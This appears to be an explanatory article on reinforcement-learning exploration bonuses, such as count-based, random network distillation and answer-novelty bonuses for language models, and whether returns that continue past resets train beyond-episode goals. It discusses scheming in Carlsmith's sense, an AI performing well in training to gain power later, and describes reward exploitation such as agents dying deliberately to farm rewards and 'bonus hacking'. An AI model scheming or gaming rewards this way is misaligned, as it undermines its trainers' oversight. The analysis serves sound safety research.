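# Exploration rewards that span episodes, and whether they train beyond-episode goals

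## What does it mean for a reward to reach across episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to collect more of them. Training usually runs in episodes, which are the stretches of interaction between resets of the environment, such as single attempts at a video game. Some methods give the agent an extra reward for reaching situations unlike any it has met so far in training, including in earlier episodes. Some of these methods also credit an action with rewards that arrive after the next reset. Engineers built these methods to help agents explore, but they also matter for AI safety. Arguments that an advanced AI might scheme against its trainers depend on the AI having goals about what happens after the episode, and ordinary episodic rewards do not directly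 train such goals.

### Returns, and where they stop

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in a given situation, or state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from an action onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

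Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and an agent collects rewards of 1, 0 and 2 in the last three steps before a reset, the return from the first of those steps is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. If the next episode opens with a reward of 10, that reward counts only when the sum continues past the reset. It is then weighted by 0.9³ = 0.729 and raises the return to 9.91, before any further rewards. The environment is the same whether or not the sum continues, and only the trainer's calculation of the return differs.

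The discount factor, γ, also limits how far ahead rewards matter. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ at 0, the agent is wholly myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T suits an agent expected to run for about T steps, so 0.99 suits about 100 steps and 0.999 about 1,000. So even when a return includes rewards from after a reset, those that come long after it count for little.

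Many algorithms do not wait for all these rewards to come in. They keep a value function, an estimate of the return to expect from each state under the current policy, and use it in place of the rewards not yet seen. This is bootstrapping. After a step that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the old state towards the target

y = r + γ·V(s′)

With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an estimate of 50 for the new state, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. When an episode ends, the environment sends a "done" signal and the algorithm uses only the reward, y = r, so the target drops to 1. Murphy covers both cases in one formula by multiplying the discounted estimate by (1 − done), so the done signal determines whether an action gets credit for anything past the reset.

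Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem that shows how cutting off the return at a time limit changes behaviour. The agent starts in state A, where staying put gives no reward. It can jump to state B for a reward of 1, but B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. If the return stops at a time limit, the best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment, because the penalties would fall after the limit. If the return continues forever, the agent should never jump, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted penalties would total 99, for a net return of −98.

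A reset does not have to stop the return, however. Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that really end from tasks that the trainer interrupts only to give the agent more varied experience. In the second case, they argue for bootstrapping at the time limit as though no interruption had occurred. They tried this on Hopper, a simulated robot that learns to hop forward. An agent trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours. Agents trained towards a fixed deadline, with the remaining time as an input, learned instead to throw themselves forward at the end to gain distance, a "photo finish" that would have led to a fall had the simulation continued.

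The value at the time limit estimates what would have followed in the same run without the reset. It includes nothing from the next episode, so this return does not yet span episodes. The million steps are not evidence of a goal about the distant future either, because a policy that hops well from each position will keep hopping for as long as the simulation runs.

### Rewards for novelty

Extrinsic reward is reward for the task itself, such as the score in a game. In many tasks it is sparse, meaning that almost every action earns nothing, so the agent has no hint of where to look. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration, even the best player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Trainers therefore add an intrinsic reward, also called an exploration bonus, which is computed by the training system rather than the game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*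 (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines the total reward as r_t = e_t + i_t, where e_t is the extrinsic reward and i_t is the exploration bonus. A bonus that is higher for states the agent has rarely met is called a novelty bonus.

The simplest novelty bonus uses a table of visit counts. If n is the number of visits to a state, the bonus can be 1/n or 1/√n. With the second formula, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The table is the novelty memory, the record the training system uses to determine what is new. Counts are of little use where hardly any state occurs twice, as with screen images, so the prediction error of a neural network trained on past observations can replace the count. Either way, the reset returns the game to its starting position but leaves the novelty memory unchanged, so a room that gave a large bonus in the agent's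 first episode may give almost none in its thousandth.

### Two kinds of episode

The word "episode" has a second use in the debate about AI deception, and the two uses can refer to different things. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AIs will behave well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode.

The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit that the trainer has chosen to call an episode, such as a game of chess or one conversation between a chatbot and a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. Its length depends on which consequences of the action causally influence the updates to the model. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January 1, 2023 to July 1. The incentivized episode cannot exceed six months,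 because no update responds to anything an action causes after July 1. It may be much shorter. If training rewards a model for the gold coins it gathers within ten minutes, and the updates respond to nothing later, the incentivized episode is ten minutes.

A trainer cannot tell from the resets how long the incentivized episode is. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, with a trainer who calls each day an episode. Whether training pushes the agent to give the reward away depends on the learning algorithm. If it does, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, are a less artificial example. As Carlsmith understands it, the usual architecture gives them an incentive to spend some of their computation on helping with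 later tokens. The incentivized episode would then be longer than one prediction, even if the trainer called each prediction an episode.

The definition counts a consequence only if it happens before the update and affects it. If a supervisor scores an action by forecasting its results, Carlsmith does not extend the incentivized episode to include those results, however good the forecast. A bootstrapped value is also a kind of forecast, so when a return uses one to estimate rewards from after a reset, the definition leaves some room for argument about how far the incentivized episode extends. Below, "episode" on its own has its ordinary meaning, a stretch between two resets.

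Scheming, in Carlsmith's sense, means performing well in training in order to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs. The AI hopes to gain this power after the incentivized episode, when training no longer responds to the results of its actions. An AI that cared only about what happens within the episode would have no use for that power, so scheming makes sense only for an AI with a beyond-episode goal, a goal about what happens afterwards.

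### Three properties that are easy to run together

People may say that a reward "spans episodes" when the reward depends on past episodes, when the return includes future ones, or when an action changes something that the reset does not undo. Each of these three can occur without the others, as some everyday cases show.

Suppose a farm pays a fruit picker by the crate and sets the rate each morning from the previous day's market price. If each working day is an episode, the pay is a history-dependent reward, meaning that its size depends on earlier episodes. Two identical crates can earn different sums if the market price was different the day before each was picked. But a single picker's crates do not move the market, so a picker who thinks only of today's wage will work just as well as one who thinks about the whole season.

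A non-episodic return keeps counting rewards after the episode resets. Suppose a child is playing on a slide, where each ride is an episode and all rides are equally enjoyable. If only the current ride counted, the child could sit at the bottom indefinitely. A child who also counts future rides runs back to the ladder. The reward for each ride doesn't depend on earlier rides, and the slide doesn't change between them.

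Suppose a chess player chips a pawn. The pawn is still chipped when the players set up the pieces for the next game. Carry-over is anything an action changes that stays changed after the reset, as the pawn does here. The chip doesn't affect the result of any game, and a player who cares only about the present game has no reason to think about it.

A little algebra shows why the distinction matters for training. Write T for the step at which the reset comes, and V(start) for the value of beginning a new episode. A non-episodic return from step t is then

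(discounted rewards before the reset) + γ^(T−t) · V(start)

If nothing carries over, V(start) is the same whatever the agent did. In episodes of fixed length, the second term therefore adds the same amount to every option and cannot change which one is best. The agent can gain from later episodes only by changing T, as the child does by hurrying, or by changing V(start), which requires something that affects later rewards to carry over. So a non-episodic return alone gives an agent no reason to prepare anything for the next episode.

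A novelty bonus that compares a state with everything seen in training is history-dependent by construction. It also involves carry-over, because each visit is recorded in a novelty memory that survives the reset. The direct effect of that carry-over is negative, since visiting a state now lowers the bonus for visiting it later. The trainer decides separately whether the return is non-episodic, and Burda and colleagues tried both episodic and non-episodic returns.

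| Case | History-dependent reward | Non-episodic return | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit picker paid at yesterday's price | yes | no | no |
| Child hurrying to the next ride | no | yes | no |
| Chipped pawn | no | no | yes |
| Carlsmith's gift of 10, with each day's return counted alone | yes | no | yes |
| Novelty bonus, return stops at the reset | yes | no | yes |
| Novelty bonus, return continues past the reset | yes | yes | yes |

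The two rows for novelty bonuses are easy to confuse. In the first, the training system uses the whole history of training to compute the current reward, but an action gets no credit for what it leads to after the episode resets.

### Why the answer is not obvious

One reason to expect these rewards to train beyond-episode goals is that, under a non-episodic return, an action gets credit for novelty that the agent finds in later games. If an agent can give up a small bonus now to earn a larger one after the reset, the policy that does so has the higher return, so training should favour it. The choice of return also affects results in practice. When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, those with a non-episodic return found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge than those whose return stopped at "game over".

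Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that goals generalise without time limits by default. He contrasts a model that has learned to follow its curiosity "on the episode" with one that has learned to follow it "over all time". Both might do well in training, but the second is arguably a closer match to a bonus that measures novelty against the whole of training. Evolution is a loose precedent for goals that extend over longer periods than the process that produced them. It has run for a few billion years, yet Carlsmith notes that some humans work toward outcomes on a scale of trillions of years.

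The first reason to doubt that these rewards train beyond-episode goals comes from the definitions. If the return counts rewards from the next game, and the updates respond to them, then the incentivized episode includes the next game. An agent that seeks novelty there is pursuing what training directly rewards. A beyond-episode goal would have to extend further, past the point where discounting or the end of training has removed all influence on the updates. A longer return doesn't reward the agent for caring about anything past that point, although it might make such a goal more likely.

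An agent may also need no goal about the future, because a habit of turning towards whatever looks unfamiliar earns novelty bonuses in every episode. The training system stores the record of past observations and compares new ones against it, so the policy need not represent earlier or later episodes. Carlsmith points out that training also penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever that goal leads the model to sacrifice reward within the incentivized episode for a benefit afterwards. An agent that sought novelty over all time would risk that penalty each time it delayed a discovery until too late to count towards its return.

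## How is novelty scored over a whole training run?

A training system that keeps a table of visit counts adds one to a state's count, n, each time the agent enters that state, then computes the bonus from the new count. The two common formulas give the following bonuses for the first four visits to a state.

| Visit | Bonus of 1/n | Bonus of 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
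| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.08 | 2.78 |

The bonuses are the same whether the four visits fall in one episode or come a thousand episodes apart. The square-root bonus shrinks more slowly than the 1/n bonus. Over the first hundred visits it adds up to about 18.6, compared with 5.2 for 1/n.

### From counts to prediction errors

Game screens hardly ever recur exactly, so in 2016 Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. It comes from a density model, a program that estimates how probable an observation is given all the observations so far. The training system takes the model's probability for the current screen, p, then trains the model on that screen once and takes the new probability, p′. The probability rises by a large proportion if the screen is unfamiliar and hardly changes if it is familiar.

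A little algebra turns this change into a count. If the model simply kept a tally of n visits in N observations, p would be n/N and p′ would be (n + 1)/(N + 1). Solving for n gives

n = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2, the same as for a state seen twice in 100 observations, and the square-root bonus is 0.71. Burda and colleagues point out that a screen the agent has never seen can still have a positive pseudo-count if it resembles earlier screens.

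Their own method, random network distillation, does without probabilities. It uses two neural networks, each of which turns an observation into a list of numbers. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor network, f̂, trains throughout the run to reproduce the target's output on whatever the agent observes. The bonus for reaching a new state s′ is the squared distance between the two outputs:

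i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

Suppose the target's output for a room is (0.4, −1.0) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.6). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After more training on similar screens, the predictor's output might be (0.4, −0.9), and the bonus drops to 0.01. The target's outputs are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn. It learns them best where it has plenty of data.

A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target everywhere, which would remove the bonus for places the agent had never been. Burda and colleagues tested for this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measuring its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not make the predictor accurate on digits it had rarely seen.

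The fixed target also avoids a fault in older bonuses, which rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. An agent can collect that kind of bonus indefinitely from anything random, such as a television showing static. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with such a bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because random variation in the controls made each crossing unpredictable. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in the target can't cause prediction errors.

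In the standard set-up, the training system runs 128 copies of the game for 128 steps and computes the bonuses before it updates the policy and the predictor. A second visit to a room within those steps therefore earns about the same bonus as the first. The trainer can also control how fast the bonus falls. Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience from the 128 copies, so that the bonus would fall no faster than it had with 32 copies.

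### What the bonus replaces

Exploration often pays off only later. An agent that finds a key in one game can use what it learned in the next, but an algorithm that counts only the current episode gives it no credit for that. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe the problem by including in the state everything the agent has observed so far. Write s for the agent's situation, h for its history of observations and h₀ for the history it starts with. The value of being in s with history h then splits into two parts:

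V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the value of information, the additional return that the best possible learner could expect because of what it has observed. The last term is the value of the situation to a learner that had learned nothing. An ideal learner would account for both, so its planning would include its own future learning. Common reinforcement learning algorithms do not inherently account for the value of information, and on this analysis novelty bonuses compensate by rewarding the learner for it immediately.

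Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21. Crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. A caterpillar with a high enough discount factor should check the bush, because it can stay if the food there is better and otherwise go back to the weed for good. With a low discount factor, it should stay on the weed and eat. If a trainer adds a bonus b for the first visit to the bush, even a wholly myopic caterpillar will go when b − 5 is greater than 21, which means b must be above 26. The trainer can therefore get exploration without training foresight.

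Trainers give novelty bonuses because exploring helps in later episodes, but an agent can get the bonus without representing that reason. This weakens the case for expecting novelty bonuses to produce long-range goals.

The usual theoretical justification for count-based bonuses, which later papers trace to Strehl and Littman (2008), is that they make up for the possibility that the agent has underestimated the value of a state it has rarely tried. The error in an average of n samples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the bonus is set to shrink at the same rate. But the bonus is only a stand-in for the value of information, and the two can differ. For example, static on a television gives a high prediction error, but seeing it doesn't help an agent earn more reward later.

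Lidayan and colleagues propose a bonus that limits the damage from such mismatches. The bonus is γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}), where φ is a score for the history, such as the number of distinct states visited so far. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten states visited, visiting an eleventh gives a bonus of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, while returning to a familiar state gives −0.1. They prove that if φ is bounded and never falls, the agent's final policy cannot maximise the combined reward by doing worse at the task. Ordinary bonuses of 1/n and 1/√n do not have this guarantee.

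### Novelty within a single episode

A training system can also empty the memory at every reset. In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) call novelty within one game "intra-life" and novelty relative to all earlier games "across-training". Their system lays a grid over each room of an Atari game and gives the agent a reward of 1 for each tile it touches for the first time in the current game. The grid clears when the agent loses its last life. The reward for a tile is therefore the same in the thousandth game as in the first, whereas a pseudo-count bonus for the same state is almost always lower in the next game.

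To argue for clearing the grid, they give the example of a hallway that ends in a locked door. An agent with an across-training bonus may explore the hallway until it earns almost no bonus there, and only later find the key somewhere else. It then has no incentive to go back and try the door. Clearing the grid makes the hallway worth visiting in every game, but it does the same for every dead end.

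*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of novelty. Its episodic memory starts empty in each episode and stores a summary of every observation. The training system compares each new observation with its nearest neighbours in that memory, counts close matches as repeat visits, and gives a reward of roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. The summaries come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, so they tend to leave out things the agent does not affect, such as pedestrians in a busy street.

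The system then multiplies this episodic bonus by a factor based on random network distillation, which persists across episodes. The factor is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the prediction error exceeds its running average, limited to between 1 and 5. It therefore never reduces the episodic bonus. For example, if a state has an episodic bonus of 0.5 and its prediction error is two standard deviations above average, the factor is 3 and the agent receives 1.5. Once the state is familiar from earlier episodes, the factor is 1 and the agent receives 0.5, however many more episodes go by.

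A bonus that changes with history is difficult for the policy because the same action in the same situation can earn different rewards at different times. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues address this by giving the policy its previous intrinsic reward as an input, along with an internal state that summarises the current episode. These inputs provide some information about how familiar the surroundings are, but the policy has no access to the record itself.

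Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, tested when each kind of memory works better. The agent had to cross a series of rooms with lava walls to reach a goal, where it received its only task reward. Without a bonus, performance was close to zero. One group of agents received a global bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a map position over all training. Another received an episodic bonus of 1 for the first visit to each position in an episode. The researchers varied the number of maps, drew one at random for each episode and averaged the reward over five runs.

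| Number of maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Keeping visit counts from earlier episodes helps the agent when there is one map but ruins its performance when there are ten. Visiting a position on any map lowers the bonus for that position on every map, so the agent gets little reward for reaching the top-left corner of a new map, even though it has never explored that corner.

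The global bonus had trouble because its memory recorded positions. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead, the global bonus scored 0.99 on an unlimited supply of the same kind of maps, while the episodic bonus scored 0.59. A message about finding an object means much the same on every map, so message counts are still informative after the map changes.

They also describe a case in which only a global bonus works reliably. There are several corridors, each of which takes a whole episode to cross, and only one has a reward at the end. An episodic bonus is the same for every corridor, so the agent may keep choosing a wrong one. A global bonus shrinks for the corridor the agent keeps choosing until another corridor offers a larger bonus, so the agent eventually tries the right one. In a related experiment on a single map of rooms and corridors, agents scored 0.96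 with the global bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus, with large differences between runs.

The agent with the global bonus only needs to compare the rewards the corridors currently give to make each switch, though its behavior might look to an observer like a search plan spanning many episodes.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Reinforcement learning on a language model often has a simpler structure than reinforcement learning on a video game. The model receives a question, such as a maths problem, and writes a response one token at a time. A program then checks the final answer. Each response is an episode, and in the single-question tasks below, nothing in one response affects the next question. The training system uses the reward to compute an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected, and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.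 GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average.

This kind of training can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that models in training eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the base model with the same number of attempts. The loss of variety also spread to questions the models had not yet solved. Researchers have responded with several kinds of exploration, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novel responses as one of five main strategies.

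Song and colleagues count how often the model has given each final answer to each question over the whole of training. The bonus is the smaller of 1 and √(1/N), where N is that count. This is the same square-root bonus as before, applied to answers instead of rooms. The table of counts stays manageable because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. To prevent what they call bonus hacking, Song and colleagues exclude the final answer from the update, so the bonus affects only the reasoning that leads to it.

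The plain bonus helped models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that repeated visits to wrong answers do harm. In mathematics, one check establishes that an answer is wrong, so the usual reason for revisiting it, uncertainty, does not apply. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive amount until its fourth appearance and a penalty after that.

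They also tried a bonus that ignores earlier batches. It penalises a response according to how many others in the same batch, all sampled together for one question, give the same answer. On unsolved questions, models trained this way gave 5.4 different answers in a batch of eight, compared with about 4.9 for those with the historical bonus and 4.8 for those with neither. However, a model with the batch bonus could give the same eight wrong answers every time the question came up, while a model with the historical bonus could fill a whole batch with whichever single answer had the lowest count.

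Counting final answers does not measure how different the reasoning was. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first converted each response into a short code and counted the codes, but most responses got the same code or neighbouring ones. They then turned to two other measures, one of which is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens under the model itself. This would be 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. Earlier training affects this measure only by changing how likely the model is to produce each response.

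The second measure uses several value estimators, or heads, which share most of one network but train on different random portions of the responses. The bonus is the standard deviation of their estimates. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this approximates a count-based bonus. The bonus fell steadily during training and was lower on the training questions than on two sets of questions the model had not trained on. The training system adds each token's bonus directly to that token's advantage, so earlier tokens get no credit for it, whereas credit for a correct answer extends back through the whole response.

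Average accuracy over four sets of maths problems rose modestly, from 48.2% to 50.6% with the probability bonus and from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen heads. The probability bonus helped only when its weight fell during training. At a constant weight, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus.

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies random network distillation to whole responses. The method, first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE, feeds the question and the complete response to a small fixed target network and a small predictor network that trains throughout the run. Scoring every partial response would bias the predictor towards openings, because only long responses have later parts. For example, five responses of 253 to 701 tokens would give it 2,434 inputs, most of them short.

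Only wrong answers receive this bonus, and the training system adds it after computing the advantage. If the bonus were added earlier, a correct response could get a negative advantage because others in its group were more novel. On Countdown-4, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 39% to 47%. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% improvement on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but that is a rise from 0.30 to 0.37 on 30 problems, or two more problems solved.

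Other measures need no additional training. *ExTra* (2026) uses the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Cosine distance measures how much two embeddings differ in direction. Such measures call for caution because the failed attempt at counting codes also relied on embeddings, and its embeddings did little to separate one line of reasoning from another.

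| Bonus | What the memory holds | Where credit for the bonus stops |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, historical | Number of times the model has given each answer to each question | End of the response |
| Song and colleagues, batch | Nothing from earlier batches | End of the response |
| Dai and colleagues, probability | No separate record, only the model's own weights | End of the response |
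| Dai and colleagues, value heads | Weights of the value heads | The token that earned it |
| Gao and colleagues | Weights of the predictor | End of the response |

All of these rewards except the batch bonus depend on earlier episodes, but none of them gives a response credit for anything that happens in a later one. Only the memory, whether a table or a set of weights, carries over. Apart from that memory, the historical bonus, both of Dai and colleagues' bonuses, and Gao and colleagues' bonus have only the first of the three properties, a history-dependent reward. The batch bonus has none of the three.

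By the same standard, a game bonus computed from a count table, a density model or a trained predictor has only the first property if the return counts only rewards earned before the reset.

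## What changes when the return continues past game over?

In most of their experiments with random network distillation, Burda and colleagues let the novelty return continue into the next game, while the return from the game's own score stopped at game over. An action could therefore get credit for unfamiliar rooms the agent reached in the next game, but not for points it scored there. An episode in these experiments is a whole game, so losing a single life does not end it.

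### Two returns for one agent

Because a return is a sum of rewards, the training system can estimate the part that comes from the game's rewards, e, separately from the part that comes from novelty bonuses, i. The agent's network has an output for each part, known as a value head. One head, V_E, estimates the extrinsic return still to come, and the other, V_I, estimates the novelty return. After a step that leads to a new state s′, their targets are

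y_E = e + γ_E · (1 − done) · V_E(s′)

y_I = i + γ_I · V_I(s′)

The extrinsic target is cut off at the done signal, as usual, but the novelty target omits the signal. When a game ends, s′ is the first screen of the next game, so that screen's value becomes part of the novelty target for the old game's last action.

Suppose the agent dies without scoring, and the opening screen has a V_E of 4 and a V_I of 3. The bonus for reaching the opening screen is close to zero because every game begins there. With both discount factors at 0.99, the extrinsic target is 0 and the novelty target is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The algorithm that Burda and colleagues used also uses rewards from several steps at a time, but it handles the reset the same way. It computes an advantage from each return, adds the two and makes actions with a positive total more likely.

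Burda and colleagues kept the extrinsic return episodic because an agent could exploit a non-episodic one by collecting a reward near the start of the game, dying on purpose and repeating the cycle forever. Suppose a reward of 1 takes 50 steps to reach and the agent can end the game 10 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.999, that reward adds 0.95 to an episodic return. If the return continues through endless restarts, repeating the cycle gives a return of 16.3, so the agent gains by resetting sooner. A novelty bonus encourages this cycle less because it shrinks as the agent sees the same screens again.

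OpenAI's blog post about the method, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, describes a bug that made the extrinsic return non-episodic. The bug set an array to zero, which removed the game-over signal from the return. The researchers noticed it only because the extrinsic value estimates looked "suspiciously periodic". Performance improved significantly each time they fixed a bug, including this one, but the post does not mention whether the agent had been restarting games deliberately.

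### What a game over costs

If the agent stays alive in state s, it can expect a novelty return of V_I(s). If its next action ends the game, it can expect γ_I · V_I(start), plus a bonus close to zero. The cost of dying is the difference:

V_I(s) − γ_I · V_I(start)

Since γ_I is close to 1, this is roughly the value of the current state minus the value of the start state. With an episodic return, the second term disappears, and the agent loses all of V_I(s) when it dies.

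Burda and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is playing a video game and attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. She will probably die, but finding the room would satisfy her curiosity. If only the current game counted, a game over would reduce her future return to zero, which might make her too cautious. They argue that the real penalty for Alice is having to replay the familiar early part of the game.

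They give no numbers, but some can be supplied. Say that staying safe has a value of 5, the secret room 12 and the start of a new game 3. The manoeuvre takes one step and succeeds 30% of the time, and the discount factor is 0.99. The value of attempting it is then

- 0.99 × (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 0) = 3.56 if the return stops at game over
- 0.99 × (0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3) = 5.64 if the return continues

Staying safe is worth 5, so the attempt is worthwhile only under the non-episodic return. Alice would need a 42% chance of success to justify the attempt under the episodic return, but only 23% under the non-episodic return.

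The example holds the values of safety and of the secret room fixed to isolate the effect of the reset. In training, those values would also change, because they would include any rewards that followed later game overs.

Alice does nothing to prepare for her next game, and its start is worth 3 whether she jumps or stays. An agent trained this way doesn't need to plan for the next game either. Training only has to make the policy more likely to attempt the jump, and the estimate of the next game's value can stay in V_I.

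### Why agents still avoid dying

Alice's case suggests that a non-episodic return makes agents more willing to risk death. A slightly earlier study by an overlapping team, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), may seem to show the reverse. The team trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The reward was the error of a network that predicted features of the next observation, and the return always continued past the reset.

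In a section headed "Death is not the end", the study describes death as just another transition, which the agent should avoid only if it is boring. The agents did avoid it, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which the network could already predict well. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and as bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

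The same formula accounts for both cases. The next table keeps Alice's other numbers and varies only the value of the start.

| Value of the start | Cost of certain death | Value of the manoeuvre | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.56 | Stay safe |
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.26 | Stay safe |
| 2 | 3.02 | 4.95 | Stay safe |
| 3 | 2.03 | 5.64 | Attempt it |
| 6 | −0.94 | 7.72 | Attempt it |

When the start is worth 3, Alice should accept a risky jump to the secret room but still avoid a pointless death, which would lower her return by 2.03. If the start becomes so familiar that its value falls to 1, she should refuse the jump too. If the start were worth more than about 5.05, dying on purpose would be better than staying safe. A non-episodic return therefore reduces the loss from dying only to the extent that the next game offers further reward.

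Another reason the curiosity study left out the done signal is that it can reveal information about the task. In many games, staying alive is most of what a player needs to do. Burda and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in Breakout. An episodic novelty return can have a similar effect, because the bonus is never negative. Suppose every screen in a game gives the same bonus of 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of these bonuses is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. An agent with an episodic return loses all of this by dying, even though no screen is more novel than any other. An agent with a non-episodic return loses nothing by dying, because the next game gives the same bonuses.

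Without the done signal, agents whose prediction network used features learned from the agent's own actions outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. In a version of Pong where one agent controlled both paddles, rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator. All the curiosity-only experiments left out the done signal, so they do not measure how much difference it would have made. The explanation for why agents avoided death fits the results, but no experiment tested it separately.

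In a few extra experiments, the researchers added points to the reward and also restored the done signal. With a single value estimate for the combined reward, the extrinsic return can't stop at game over while the novelty return continues. Random network distillation solved this problem with two value heads.

### Results in Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues compared episodic and non-episodic novelty returns in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first level has 24 rooms. They first trained agents on the novelty bonus alone, without game points, and ran each version five times. The non-episodic agents found more rooms and reached higher game scores than the episodic ones. Scores rose because an agent must pick up keys, which earn points, to open doors to new rooms. The scores did not stay high because the agent had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it had become familiar.

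Non-episodic agents with a discount factor of 0.999 found more rooms than those with 0.99. One run found 21 of the 24 rooms, and four of the five runs at 0.999 reached a best score of 6,700.

The researchers then added the extrinsic reward, with its return stopping at game over and both discount factors at 0.99. A non-episodic novelty return still led to more rooms than an episodic one, but the gap was smaller and the average scores were about the same. They suggest that the extrinsic reward helped preserve useful behaviour with either novelty return. The gap was larger for policies with a memory of the current game than for those without, but results with memory also varied more between runs.

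The second value head, which a non-episodic novelty return requires, was a possible confound. Burda and colleagues tested this by giving two heads to an agent whose returns were both episodic. It did slightly worse than an agent with one head, so the extra head alone does not explain the additional rooms.

These results fit the story about Alice, but they do not show that the agents explored more because they expected novelty in the next game. A trained predictor still makes small errors on familiar screens, so even well-known rooms may give a small, steady bonus. With an episodic return, death ends that bonus, which gives the agent a reason to stay alive, as in the example with 0.05 per step. Agents with a non-episodic return might therefore explore more simply because death no longer ends the bonus. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give episodic agents a reward at game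 over equal to the average value of a new game, then check whether the gap in the number of rooms explored remained.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often kept putting itself in danger by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which would keep the bonus high. With a non-episodic return, the agent also loses less future reward if it dies. However, they do not report whether agents with an episodic novelty return behaved differently, so this behavior may come from the bonus alone.

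Random network distillation's best-known result is weaker evidence about the effect of the non-episodic return. The method reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same algorithm without a bonus. But that comparison added the bonus and the non-episodic return together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The agent that kept moving between two rooms because its bonus rewarded unpredictable crossings also had a non-episodic novelty return, and it scored only 400.

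### How far the credit reaches

At the two discount factors that Burda and colleagues tried, distant rewards keep the following weights.

| Steps until the reward | Weight at 0.99 | Weight at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
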